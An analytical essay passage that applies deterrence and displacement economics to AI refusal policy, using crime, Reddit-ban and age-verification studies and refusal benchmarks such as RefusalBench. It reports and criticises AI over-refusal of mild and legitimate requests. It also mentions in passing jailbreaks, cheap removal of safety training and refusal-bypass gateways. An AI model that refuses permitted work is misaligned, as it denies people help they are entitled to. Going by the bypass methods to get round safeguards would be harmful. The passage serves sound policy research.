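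These results suggest that legislators and judges act roughly as the theory recommends, but they do not show that criminals respond. The 2017 working paper reports that steeper penalties go with less severe crimes, but the published version does not mention this finding in its abstract or conclusion. Iyengar's study is more useful for judging how people behave when penalties change.

### When crime moves and when it doesn't

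Longer prison sentences threaten people with punishment after the act, while situational crime prevention makes the act harder to carry out, with better locks, street lighting or cameras. A refusal is more like a lock than a prison sentence, because it withholds help and leaves the user free to try elsewhere. The usual objection to locks is that burglars will just go to the next house, and refusals face the same objection.

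Situational crime prevention measures often don't cause offenders to switch to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which included 574 checks for these kinds of displacement. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell where nobody had taken any new measures, perhaps because offenders did not know exactly how far the protection extended. In the 13 studies where the sizes of the effects could be compared, when crime moved to nearby areas, it tended to rise there by less than it fell in the protected area.

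Later reviews of policing that concentrates on small areas reached similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) found no significant overall change in crime in the surrounding areas, though it tended to fall. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), who reviewed 65 studies of patrols at crime "hot spots", found that crime in nearby areas was more likely to fall than to rise.

These reviews can miss crime that moves a long way. Researchers usually check the adjoining streets, because they have data for them and expect any movement to show up there. A researcher who looked only at California would have counted the offenders who left for Nevada as a success of the three-strikes law. The reviews do show that not every prevented crime reappears elsewhere. Many offenders act on a nearby opportunity, and some give up when it disappears.

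### Communities banned from Reddit

Moving is easier online, where a banned group can open a new website within days. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed r/The_Donald and r/Incels, two communities that moved to their own sites after the discussion platform Reddit acted against them. The first was for supporters of Donald Trump, and the second was for men who resented their lack of sexual relationships.

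Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on their new sites than they had had on Reddit. But users of the former r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation after the move. The former r/Incels showed no comparable change overall.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much posting falls and how much the hostile share rises. A forum with 1,000 posts a day, 10% of them hostile, has 100 hostile posts a day. If the move doubles the hostile share and cuts the total to 400, hostile posts fall to 80, but if the total drops only to 600, they rise to 120. A ban can make a community more extreme and still reduce the amount of extreme material, as California's law raised the violent share of crime while violent crime fell. Post counts don't measure what the remaining members might do offline, and a few people who become much more radical could outweigh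 a large fall in volume.

The loss of newcomers may be the most lasting effect. People can come across a Reddit forum while browsing for something else, but they have to look for a separate website. The members who follow a community to a separate website are likely to be the more committed ones.

### Age checks on pornography

Since 2023, many American states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. The largest site, Pornhub, complied in Louisiana and blocked visitors from most of the other states with such laws, while some competitors ignored the laws. Users who did not want to show identification could visit a site that did not require it, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a connection appear to come from another state.

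*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in states with age-verification laws against weighted combinations of states without them. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51%. Searches for XVideos, a large site that did not comply, rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by about 24%.

Adding the percentages would not show how many people moved, because each is a share of a different starting level. The search data also doesn't include people's ages, so it could look the same whether the law largely worked, with adults changing sites and children giving up, or failed because the opposite happened. The study does show a large shift towards suppliers who ignored the rule. A customer who leaves a compliant site for one that ignores age checks may also lose other protections, such as checks that the people in a video consented to its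 publication.

### What carries over to AI models

Moving elsewhere takes much more effort in some of these cases than in others. An offender who leaves California has to travel, find targets and learn an unfamiliar area, while a pornography user only has to type a different address. Taking a refused request to an open-weight model on a company's website is much more like typing a different address, so displacement is probably higher for AI than the low rates found in studies of locks and patrols. Running a large model on one's own equipment takes more effort, and the crime studies may be a better guide to people whom that effort would deter.

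The alternative also has to be worth using. A forum loses much of its value when most of its members stay behind, which helps to explain why the banned Reddit communities shrank. But a video is just as good on another site, and an AI model works equally well however many people use it. A provider should therefore not expect displacement to shrink an activity as much as it did for those communities. The exception is difficult work, such as building an attack tool, for which open-weight models may still not be good enough.

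The people who move are not a random sample. In California and on Reddit, a harsher mix of behavior could come from casual participants dropping out or from individuals getting worse. The same problem will affect any attempt to judge refusals from what people do with unrestricted models. If most users with mild requests give up and most attackers switch to those models, severe requests will make up a large share of the activity there, even if refusals never led anyone to ask for something worse.

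California's law reduced violent crime on balance, by Iyengar's figures, because the prospect of 25 years in prison stopped many people from offending. An AI provider that refuses a request makes no comparable threat, since the worst it can usually do is close the account. Refusals may therefore provide less of the deterrence that offset the effects of flat penalties in California.

An offender who left California for Nevada or Arizona still faced the police there, and a robbery would still normally bring a longer sentence than a theft. Committing a worse crime and leaving the state were separate responses to California's law. An unrestricted model refuses nothing, so one mild refusal elsewhere could lead a user both to switch to it and to ask for something worse. The closest parallel in these studies is the former r/The_Donald, whose members became more hostile after moving to a site with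 looser rules. Members of r/Incels made a similar move without the same increase in hostility.

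## When refusing mild requests increases severe misuse

Marginal deterrence does not carry over directly to AI models, because a refusal withholds help without punishing anyone. If stealing a lamb and stealing a sheep are both punished by hanging, a thief does better to steal the sheep. But a user who cannot get a hosted model to analyse an attack log gains nothing by asking it for an attack tool, which it would refuse under either a uniform or a graded policy. So if there were only one hosted model and its refusals always held, refusing mild requests would not lead anyone to ask for something worse.

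Some users get past refusals with a jailbreak, a way of wording or staging a request so that the model answers it. Suppose that a jailbreak works one time in five, and that whenever it fails the provider closes the account, which is worth 2 to the user. Trying for mild help worth 8 brings an expected gain of 1.6 and an expected loss of 1.6, so the user gains nothing on average. Trying for severe help worth 15 brings an expected gain of 3 for the same loss. Because the penalty is the same for both requests, it deters the mild request but not the severe one. A provider can avoid this by closing accounts only over severe requests. Jailbreaks have also become harder to find. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, a study of cybercrime forums, report that since late 2024 most have worked for only a few days or a week.

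Uniform refusal causes a larger problem when users can turn to another supplier. A user who wants help with a mild request has to switch suppliers, and can then get help with a severe one without extra effort. The provider has therefore made help with mild requests as hard to get as help with severe ones, even though it has not punished anyone.

No published work appears to apply marginal deterrence to refusals by name. The closest is Kireyev and Vitorino's *User preferences for large language model refusals*, which uses data from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models, to estimate how refusals affect which model people choose and whether they make a risky request. Visitors see both answers side by side, so they can switch models without effort, and the data don't show how the effort of switching would affect their behavior. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for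 AI Safety Investment*, models how competition affects what companies spend on safety, but the harms are accidents such as bad advice, not deliberate misuse. Linder and colleagues come close to recommending a graded response, but their argument is that bans on whole topics harm defenders.

### A model of switching

This example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A user values mild help at m and severe help at s, and starting to use an unrestricted model has a switching cost of k. The hosted model refuses every severe request, while the unrestricted model grants every request and does the work equally well. The value s already accounts for deterrents such as conscience or fear of arrest, so it is zero for a person who would never attack anyone.

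Under uniform refusal, a user who stays gets nothing, and a user who switches gets m + s − k. The user therefore switches if:

m + s > k

Under a graded response, a user who stays gets m. Switching still brings m + s − k, so it is the better choice only if:

s > k

Mild help drops out of the second condition because the user has it either way.

Now take 1,000 users and a switching cost of 10.

| Number of users | Value of mild help (m) | Value of severe help (s) | Under uniform refusal | Under a graded response |
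|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 12 | 0 | Switch, but make no severe requests | Stay |
| 90 | 8 | 4 | Switch and make severe requests | Stay |
| 10 | 8 | 15 | Switch and make severe requests | Switch and make severe requests |

Under uniform refusal, 100 people get severe help elsewhere, compared with 10 under a graded response. The difference is the 90 opportunistic users, who don't find it worth switching for severe help alone but do for mild and severe help together.

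If those 90 people valued mild help at 3 instead of 8, the two kinds of help together would be worth only 7 to them, so they would stay under either policy and both policies would lead to 10 severe users. Uniform refusal would still drive away the 900 people with no severe use in mind, so a provider could lose most of its users on a subject without causing any additional severe misuse. The argument requires opportunistic users who want mild help enough to switch when it is refused, and nobody has counted how many there are.

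The model also assumes that what people want is fixed. If one in a hundred of the 900 became interested in attacks after moving, perhaps through people they met in the process, uniform refusal would add another nine severe users. Some members of r/The_Donald became more hostile after leaving Reddit. Although a chatbot is not a community, a similar change is conceivable among AI users.

The share of severe users among those who switch to the unrestricted model is a misleading way to compare the policies. In the example, the graded response produces a tenth as many severe users as uniform refusal, but their share is 100% rather than 10% because the graded response keeps everyone else on the hosted model.

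Most actual policies fall between the two extremes. If a hosted model refuses a share r of mild requests, a user gets (1 − r)m by staying and switches if s + rm > k. With k at 10, the 90 opportunistic users leave only if the model refuses more than three-quarters of their mild requests. Real users would have different thresholds, so departures would rise gradually as refusals became more common. But a provider might keep most of its opportunistic users without granting every mild request.

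### What happens as switching gets cheaper

In the model, the case against uniform refusal gets stronger as switching gets easier, but only up to a point.

| Switching cost (k) | Severe users under uniform refusal | Severe users under a graded response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |

When switching costs 3, the 90 people who value severe help at 4 will switch to get it, even if the model helps them with mild requests. When switching costs 25, nobody switches under either policy. The policies can give different results only between these two costs, and even there they sometimes give the same result, as they do at 13.

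This matters because switching models has been getting easier. For people who can use an open-weight model by opening a different website, switching may take almost no effort, and then anyone who even slightly wants help with severe misuse will get it. Many others have already switched for unrelated reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting on Chinese open-weight models in the American economy, lists cost, customization and near-frontier performance as the reasons for their adoption, but not refusals. A company that chose such a model to save money has already switched, so an American provider's refusals don't affect what the company's staff can ask.

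The case against uniform refusal is strongest for users who still find it very inconvenient to switch models. These might include people who need to run a large model on their own equipment, or whose employers control which software they install.

### What the extra mild help costs

With a switching cost of 10, the graded response prevents 90 people from getting severe help without increasing the number who get mild help, since all 1,000 get it under either policy. Under the graded response, 990 of them get mild help from the hosted model instead of an unrestricted one.

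With a switching cost of 20 and the original values, the graded response reduces the number of severe users from 10 to 0, but 990 more people get mild help. Under uniform refusal, those 990 give up on mild help because it is worth less to them than the switching cost. The other ten switch, because mild and severe help together are worth 23 to them. Under the graded response, all 1,000 stay, since nobody values severe help at more than 15.

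Suppose each severe user does 50 units of harm. The graded response then prevents 500 units, so it reduces total harm only if the mild help does less than 500 / 990, or about 0.51, units of harm per person. If one in 200 of the newly helped people used that help to do 50 units of harm, the average would be 0.25 and total harm would fall, but if one in 50 did, the average would be 1 and total harm would rise.

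More generally, a graded response reduces total harm if:

severe users avoided × harm per severe user > people newly given mild help × harm per person

The harm from mild help should be counted net of its benefits, as it was for the driver hurrying to hospital in the theory of penalties. The net harm of explaining a single command is probably negative, because nearly everyone who asks is learning or defending something. In that case the graded response is better than uniform refusal even if it prevents no severe misuse. The calculation matters for more serious requests, where some of the people who ask will do damage with the answer.

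The graded response can also add harm without reducing severe misuse. In the variant where the 90 opportunistic users value mild help at 3, they gave up under uniform refusal with a switching cost of 10. A graded response gives them mild help and leaves the number of severe users at 10, so no reduction in severe misuse offsets any net harm from the mild help. Someone deciding on a refusal policy therefore needs to know what refused users do now. If they have mostly gone elsewhere, helping them adds little harm, but if they have mostly given up, the refusals were working and relaxing them has to be justified by the severe misuse it prevents.

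### When an account is worth keeping

Losing an account can be a penalty, unlike a refusal, and a graded response makes that penalty larger. Each of the 90 opportunistic users has a switching cost of 10. Under the graded response, the account gives such a user mild help worth 8. If the provider closes it, the user can switch and end up with 8 + 4 − 10 = 2. Losing the account therefore leaves the user 6 worse off, which is more than the 4 that severe help is worth. The user has good reason not to try a severe request on the hosted model, even if it might succeed. Under uniform refusal, the account gives this user no help on the subject, so the threat of closing it is much weaker.

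But the provider does harm if it carries out its threat to close an account. The banned user's best option is then to switch to an unrestricted model, which will supply the attack tool as well as help with mild requests. Closing an opportunistic user's account by mistake has the same effect as refusing all of that user's mild requests. Criminals on forums do cite account bans as a reason to leave. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) found people at all skill levels exploring models they could run themselves, to avoid both moderation and bans.

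### Whether mild demand pays for unrestricted tools

Refused users might also make severe misuse easier for other people by giving unrestricted services enough customers to survive. Suppose a service costs 5,000 to run and divides this equally among its users. Moving there also takes each user effort equivalent to 5. With 1,000 users, each pays 5, so the total switching cost is 10, as before. If a graded response keeps 990 of them on the hosted model, the remaining ten would have to pay 500 each. None would pay that much, so the service would close, leaving no severe users.

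Available evidence suggests this effect is weak, because unrestricted tools often don't depend on paying customers. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that many of the websites it studied were free to use, and that people kept making custom images for strangers without any obvious payment. Hughes and colleagues found that many posts about "dark AI" services on cybercrime forums were requests for free access. The apparent developers of one such service, which later left the market, admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot built on a free open-weight model, and that anyone could do as well with a jailbreak.

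The most capable open-weight models depend even less on refused users. The House Homeland Security Committee describes their release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital. If that is right, the models would exist whether or not American providers refused mild requests. Once a developer has released the weights, they stay in circulation even if the developer loses customers. Demand from refused users could still matter for paid services that host unrestricted models for people who can't run their own.

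### What the provider stops seeing

A provider also can no longer monitor users who leave. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and biological misuse. The company used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and in some cases it passed intelligence to authorities and other companies. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that hosted models are safer, and disrupting an account does not necessarily prevent a crime. But the company could not have done any of this work if the same people had run a model on their own computers.

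The host of an open-weight model could keep similar records, but it may not share them. In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies behind those models do not report criminal use. He describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwanese government systems in which up to eight AI agents worked for four days and compromised at least 85 accounts. The security firm that investigated could not identify the model the attackers had used.

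The value of the logs depends on how well mild requests reveal severe intentions. Suppose all 1,000 people in the example make their mild requests on the hosted model, including the ten attackers, who use an unrestricted model only for their other requests. If the provider's monitoring flags half of the attackers and 5% of everyone else, it flags five attackers and about 50 other people, so only one flag in eleven is correct. Such flags are useful to an investigator who can look further, but they would be a poor basis for closing accounts, especially because some of the other 50 people would then switch to an unrestricted model and become severe users. Careful attackers would also keep their mild requests off the hosted model, so the logs would mainly expose careless ones.

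Some users who think they have left commercial models are still using them. Google reports that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, actually relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The providers of such models still receive the requests and can shut the service down, though they may see only a single reseller's account instead of the individual customers.

### Whether the provider can tell requests apart

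Shavell argues for equal sanctions under specific enforcement, and a filter that sorts requests by severity is more like a set of specialised police squads than a general patrol. His argument therefore seems to imply that a provider with a good filter need not treat mild misuse more gently than severe misuse.

However, the state in Shavell's model still tries less hard to catch mild offenders, so his result does not support uniform refusal. A provider that did the same would refuse mild requests less often than severe ones, which is a graded response. Shavell's state can also pursue the severe act wherever it takes place. A provider can put more effort into stopping requests for attack tools on its own service, but it cannot stop the same request on an unrestricted model. It can only try to prevent that request by helping with mild requests, which might keep the user from leaving.

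A more serious difficulty is that filters make mistakes. The technology writer Mike Loukides points out that no filter perfectly separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, and that the only way to be sure of stopping every dangerous request is to reject everything. Uniform refusal comes close to rejecting everything, while a graded response depends on the filter sorting requests correctly.

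Suppose that one severe user in ten gets past the filter under a graded response, while uniform refusal lets nobody through. With a switching cost of 10, the 90 opportunistic users stay on the hosted model. If they all ask for severe help, nine succeed. Adding the ten attackers who have switched makes 19 severe users, far fewer than the 100 under uniform refusal. With a switching cost of 20, all 100 people who want severe help stay on the hosted model and ten of them succeed. Uniform refusal also results in ten severe users at that switching cost, so the graded response doesn't reduce severe misuse and gives 990 more people mild help. The threat of losing a useful account would stop some people from trying to get severe help, which would lower the number of severe users under the graded response.

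How accurate a filter has to be therefore depends on what users do when refused. If most switch to an unrestricted model, even a filter that lets some severe requests through improves on uniform refusal, because those users would have got severe help anyway. If most give up, the provider needs to be very sure of its filter before it relaxes any refusals.

### Whether weaker alternatives limit the damage

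So far we have assumed that the unrestricted model is as good as the hosted one. If it is worse, fewer people will switch, and those who do can do less harm with it. This is a good reason to think that displacement does limited damage, but it doesn't make the two policies equivalent.

Suppose the unrestricted model provides the full value of mild help but only 60% of the value of severe help, and the switching cost k is 10. Severe help is then worth 2.4 to each of the 90 opportunistic users and 9 to each of the ten attackers. Under uniform refusal, all 100 still switch, because mild help is worth another 8 to each of them, which brings the total above 10. Under a graded response, even the attackers stay, because 9 is less than the switching cost. If harm per severe user also falls by 40%, from 50 to 30, uniform refusal causes 3,000 units of harm instead of 5,000, and the graded response causes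 none instead of 500. If the model provides only 40% of the value of severe help, the opportunistic users stay under either policy, and the attackers switch only under uniform refusal.

The alternative's weakness reduces the harm under both policies, but it also means that some attackers would switch to it only because their mild requests were refused. This is close to the actual situation, since open-weight models lag least on easy requests.

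Hughes and colleagues provide the best evidence that alternatives to commercial models have been weak. They collected 97,895 forum discussions of AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely. As jailbreaks for commercial models became unreliable, forum users turned to jailbreaks for open-weight models on their own computers, but these models were slower, needed expensive equipment and were of "far lower quality". The researchers found no significant sign of beginners succeeding with them. Beginners mostly preferred ready-made attack scripts, which already circulate on the forums. This suggests that severe help from an AI model adds little for many opportunistic users, because they can get much of it without one.

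The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it could easily miss skilled groups who work in private. Most of its evidence also predates the best current open-weight models. In *The Agentic Era Arrives*, the security company Check Point reaches a similar view of ordinary criminals, calling self-hosted models "aspirational but limited". However, it expects skilled criminals to leave few traces on forums. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that attackers cannot simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, although such models already speed up experts' work. The protection that comes from alternative models being weak is therefore least reliable against the people who can do the most harm.

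When Hughes and colleagues added data up to July 2026, they found that forum users had taken up Anthropic's Claude in large numbers, mostly for ordinary programming in their criminal businesses. The switching model predicts this for people who can get mild help from a hosted model. But the forum users may have chosen Claude just because it was better, and the forum posts aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

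### Who argues that restrictions displace users

Several writers have argued, without using the theory of marginal deterrence, that restrictions on AI send people to less controlled models. Gomes (2026) makes the most general version of the argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative moves activity from places that can be partly audited to places with very little oversight. He expects people to use unapproved tools in secret or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. He thinks more of the activity would remain auditable if governments combined restrictions with monitored and subsidised access. This proposal follows the same logic as a graded response.

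Gomes's evidence is mostly about other kinds of restriction. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite American export controls. This shows that determined buyers get around a hardware ban, but these buyers are like the ten attackers, who would switch under any policy. He also cites the growth of the model-sharing site Hugging Face to more than two million public models, but that growth could have many causes.

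His third piece of evidence is a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These employees mostly had mild purposes, so their displacement is closer to the case of refusals. But many of the public services they turned to are hosted models with filters and logs, which suggests that people who meet a restriction may go to the most convenient supplier rather than the least restricted one.

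Gomes has stronger evidence that people can remove safeguards cheaply. He cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The method worked on both an open-weight model and a hosted model that customers could retrain. For a user with the necessary skill, removing refusals adds almost nothing to the switching cost.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues more directly from refusals. He cites the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, when a hosted model refused to analyse the attack logs and the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. In the terms of the model, Hugging Face is one of the 900, because it wanted mild help badly enough to switch and had no severe use in mind. The case shows that a refusal can push a legitimate user to an open-weight model, but it does not show any increase in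 misuse. Ng also notes that switching meant Hugging Face did not have to send sensitive data to an outside company, so some defenders might prefer an open-weight model even if nobody refused them. He accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests but objects to refusing defenders, and a graded response would largely meet that objection.

Cisco's security research group, Talos, uses the same incident to argue that refusals impose a "safety penalty" on defenders but not on attackers. The student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied also supports the claim that refusals burden defenders. To show that attackers avoid the penalty, Talos asserts that state-sponsored hackers "simply moved" to unrestricted models after providers banned them, but it gives no source. Even if they did, hackers employed by a state are committed attackers, so their move would support the claim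 that bans displace people, but not the claim that refusing mild requests creates new severe users.

Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to arrange a fallback. It suggests, among other things, a gateway that detects a refusal and automatically sends the same request to a smaller, unrestricted model. This would have solved Hugging Face's problem within seconds. It would also spare everyone who uses the gateway the effort of switching models. An employee who would never have set up an unrestricted model could then get an attack tool just by asking the hosted model and being refused. Talos wants the company to apply its own safeguards, and the company would at least have a record of the requests. But unless the gateway distinguishes requests about a log from requests for an attack tool, the company's staff will be able to make severe requests with no extra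 effort.

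## How to measure whether a model refuses mild and severe requests alike

A provider or an outside tester can find out how graded a model's refusals are by asking for help at several levels of severity and comparing the refusal rates. The work has five steps:

1. Write matched prompts that differ only in severity. In the break-in example, the tester would use the same attack log, company and stated purpose for all three requests, so that an alarming phrase in one of them cannot explain the result.
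2. Add some prompts that any careful provider would refuse. A model that answers even these lacks working safeguards on the subject, however sensible its other answers look.
3. Send each prompt several times through the route that users have, with the provider's filters switched on.
4. Label each answer as full help, partial help or refusal.
5. Calculate the refusal rate at each level. The refusal gradient is the rate for severe requests minus the rate for mild ones.

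### Why one overall rate misleads

Suppose that a tester sends two models equal numbers of mild, middling and severe requests.

| Model | Mild | Middling | Severe | Overall | Refusal gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 98% | 47.7% | 93 points |
| B | 45% | 48% | 50% | 47.7% | 5 points |

The overall refusal rates are identical, but Model A has a graded policy and Model B refuses almost at random. Model B refuses nearly half of the mild requests and helps with half of the severe ones.

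The overall rate also depends on the mix of requests. If 1,000 real requests consist of 900 mild, 90 middling and 10 severe ones, Model A refuses about 91 and Model B about 453. Model A's overall rate falls from 47.7% to 9% even though its policy hasn't changed.

The gradient can also mislead if a tester reports it alone. A model that refuses no mild requests and half of the severe ones has a gradient of 50 points, as does one that refuses half of the mild requests and all of the severe ones. The first model helps attackers too much, and the second gives many people with mild requests a reason to switch. A useful report therefore gives the refusal rate at every level as well as the gradient.

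### Biology requests in RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full procedure. It tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design, sending each prompt to each model five times. The prompts form 47 bundles of three. Within a bundle, the task stays the same, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and only the target changes. The mild prompt targets a human protein, the middle one targets a protein from a dangerous microbe, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the severe one targets a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms.

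A separate set of 15 prompts asked for practical help making something more harmful, with no defensive or medical purpose. The table gives the refusal rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Mild | Middle | Severe | Overall | Refusal gradient | Clearly harmful set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 3.8 points | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 23.4 points | 100% |
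| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 67.1 points | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 29.8 points | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 78.7 points | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 2.7% | 6.4 points | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4 points | 1.3% |

Overall refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models. Kimi K2.6 refused the most and came close to uniform refusal. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often, and its refusal rate rose the most steeply with the severity of the request.

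A small gradient can have several causes. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly every prompt, and Llama 3.3 refused almost none. Nemotron 3 Super answered most of the severe prompts in the bundles but refused 89% of the clearly harmful set, so its refusal rate does rise steeply with severity, but only above the range the bundles cover.

The change from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 shows how a stricter policy can flatten the gradient. Refusals of mild requests more than doubled, while refusals of severe ones were already at 100%. Opus 4.7 usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and no prompt changed in the other direction. Someone who saw only the overall refusal rate rise from 75% to 91% might have concluded that the model had become safer.

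Weidener and colleagues count every refusal at the severe level as correct, which is questionable because they label severity by the target rather than by the harm the answer could do. A protein that binds tightly to a toxin might be an antidote, for example, so some of the severe requests that Grok 4.20 answered may have deserved an answer. The clearly harmful set avoids this problem but has only 15 prompts, so a model that refuses all of them might still answer up to about one in five similar prompts.

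### Separating judgement from strictness

The gradient mixes how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones with how readily it refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the two with a method from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

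separation: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

With the usual small correction for perfect scores, the RefusalBench rates give a separation of about 2.7 for Grok 4.20 and about 3.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, although Grok has the larger gradient. The size of Opus 4.5's lead depends heavily on the correction, because it refused every severe request. But its smaller gradient seems to come from a stricter threshold (−1.2, against 0.5 for Grok), not from a poorer ability to tell mild requests from severe ones. A provider in that position could probably answer many more mild requests while letting few severe ones through. A provider whose model has low separation needs a better filter before it relaxes the threshold.

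### Filters and access routes

In RefusalBench, refusals varied far more with a model's provider than with its country. Weidener and colleagues found no clear difference between American and Asian models, although they had too few models to detect a moderate one. After adjusting for task and severity, they found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others. An odds ratio makes the gap look larger than the refusal rates do. On mild requests, Anthropic's models refused 43.8% and the others 12.9%. The odds ratio is imprecise because it rests on four models from one company, and the data are consistent with any value from about 6 to 78.

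Much of the effect seems to come from Anthropic's filters and not from the models' weights, because every refusal by an Anthropic model in the clearly harmful set came back as a filter notice. Weidener and colleagues also stress that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals in the main test carry the reason code "safety policy", which could suggest that the company uses a few standard replies. But their scoring rules gave filtered answers that code automatically, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

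A follow-up test supports the same conclusion. Weidener and colleagues reran 36 of the prompts on five models, using four versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models moved by less than 7 points, while Amazon Nova Pro's went from 0% to 87% under instructions to refuse whenever in doubt. The Anthropic models' rates had less room to rise but plenty of room to fall, and telling the models that the user was a credentialed researcher did not lower them. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of mild requests from 42% to 62%. Claims of authorisation had similarly backfired for the students in the cybersecurity competition.

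A filter can still produce a graded policy. When the target was a human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. At the middle level, they refused 35% of requests to write analysis scripts and all requests of other kinds. The filter therefore appears to respond to both the organism and what the user could do with the answer.

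Test results apply only to the access route that the tester used. The same model can have different refusal rates in the developer's own app, on a cloud host and as a downloaded copy. A tester who wants to know what a refused user would find elsewhere has to test each route separately.

### Requests about rules and politics

A refusal can also depend on things other than severity. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) examined whether models consider if a rule deserves to be obeyed. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help evading a rule and put them to 18 model configurations, some of which were the same model with reasoning on or off. In most requests, the rule was unjust, absurd or unfairly applied, came from a body with no right to impose it, or had a justified exception. The rest concerned fair rules, for comparison.

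The models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests about bad rules and 4.2% of those about fair ones. They made some distinction, but they turned away three-quarters of the people who had a good reason to break the rule. Dangerous content does not fully explain this, because the models still withheld help 59.6% of the time when the answer required no hazardous knowledge. In more than half of their refusals, they discussed whether the rule was justified.

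Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about bad rules and 33.5% of those about fair ones. That 24.5-point difference is above the average of about 20, but Pattison and colleagues call the model permissive rather than discerning. The GPT-5.4 configurations helped with only 8 to 11% of the requests about bad rules.

Pattison and colleagues count a sympathetic answer that sends the user to a lawyer as a refusal, so these refusal rates are not comparable with those in RefusalBench. The claims in their requests are also true by design, whereas a real provider has only the user's word that a landlord's rule is unjust.

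The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers political requests. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, collected 13,524 answers from ten models in March 2026. It asked the models for protest flyers and satirical poems, opinions about leaders and governments, and material that justified or satirised violence against them. Half of the ten places it asked about enforce laws against criticising the authorities.

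| Request | Refusals, places without enforced laws | Refusals, places with enforced laws |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or poem | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material about violence | 94% | 92% |

The average refusal rate rises by 80 percentage points from criticism to violence for the first group of places and by 58 for the second. The rise is smaller for the second group almost entirely because the models refused more of the mild requests. Individual models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of the requests for critical material about the first group and 59% about the second, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none about either.

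The models' explanations were a poor guide to these differences. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said it made no protest material about any political leader, but it produced a flyer against the American president all five times. A tester should therefore infer the policy from the pattern of answers.

The Board switched off the cloud hosts' content filters to study the underlying models, so its figures may not match what people see in a chatbot. The 41% for opinions also includes balanced answers that didn't say yes or no, which many users would not regard as refusals.

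### Tests that focus on one end

Older tests of false refusals mostly use harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. XSTest has 250 such prompts, OR-Bench has about 80,000, and *FalseReject* (2025) adds model answers that developers can use for training. The older sets have become so easy that they no longer separate current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran ten public prompt sets on six models and found that the models answered nearly everything in the classic false-refusal tests.

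False refusals continue in specialised fields that those tests barely cover. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal to 10 of 610 mental-health conversations, mostly about psychiatric medication or from clinicians asking about a patient. Claude Fable 5 refused three others, all about diseases such as Alzheimer's. None of the other 18 models refused any. Opus 5's rate of 1.6% is low, but a clinician who regularly asks about medication would be refused much more often.

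In CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism described a pilot test of severe requests. His team graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single prompt with no follow-up. Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help, beyond what an ordinary web search would provide.

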